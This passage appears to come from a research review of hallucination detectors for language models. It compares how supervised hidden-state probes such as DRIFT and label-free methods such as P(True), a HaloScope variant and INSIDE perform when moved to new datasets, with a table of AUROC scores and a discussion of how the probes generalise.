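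The average is somewhat unfair to probes, because DRIFT didn't work on the medical, legal or RAGTruth data even when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. The next table covers only the three datasets where DRIFT learned something, and adds three methods that use no correctness labels.

| Training data | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, trained on HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.602 | 0.725 |
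| DRIFT, trained on TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| DRIFT, trained on HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.595 | 0.804 |
| P(True), no training | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| HaloScope variant, no labels | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| INSIDE, no training | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

P(True) outperformed the transferred probe in four of the six cases, so a method without labels can outperform a supervised probe on a new domain. Of the two methods based on hidden-state geometry, only the HaloScope variant did so, and only against the probe trained on TruthfulQA. Given how the study implemented these methods, this doesn't rule out better results from the original versions. Another problem with the table is that DRIFT's AUROCs on its own training datasets are lower than in the main results, where it reached 0.96, 0.73 and 0.91.

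Other evidence also suggests that probes lose much of their advantage when the task changes. The hidden-state classifier that Chuang and colleagues tested on windows of text fell close to chance on a new task. Probes can lose less accuracy when the change is smaller. In its original tests, SAPLMA worked fairly well on topics missing from its training data, but all the topics used short statements that were either true or false. Li and colleagues include PRISM, which was designed to work across domains, but they train and test it on the same dataset, so their benchmark doesn't show whether it does.
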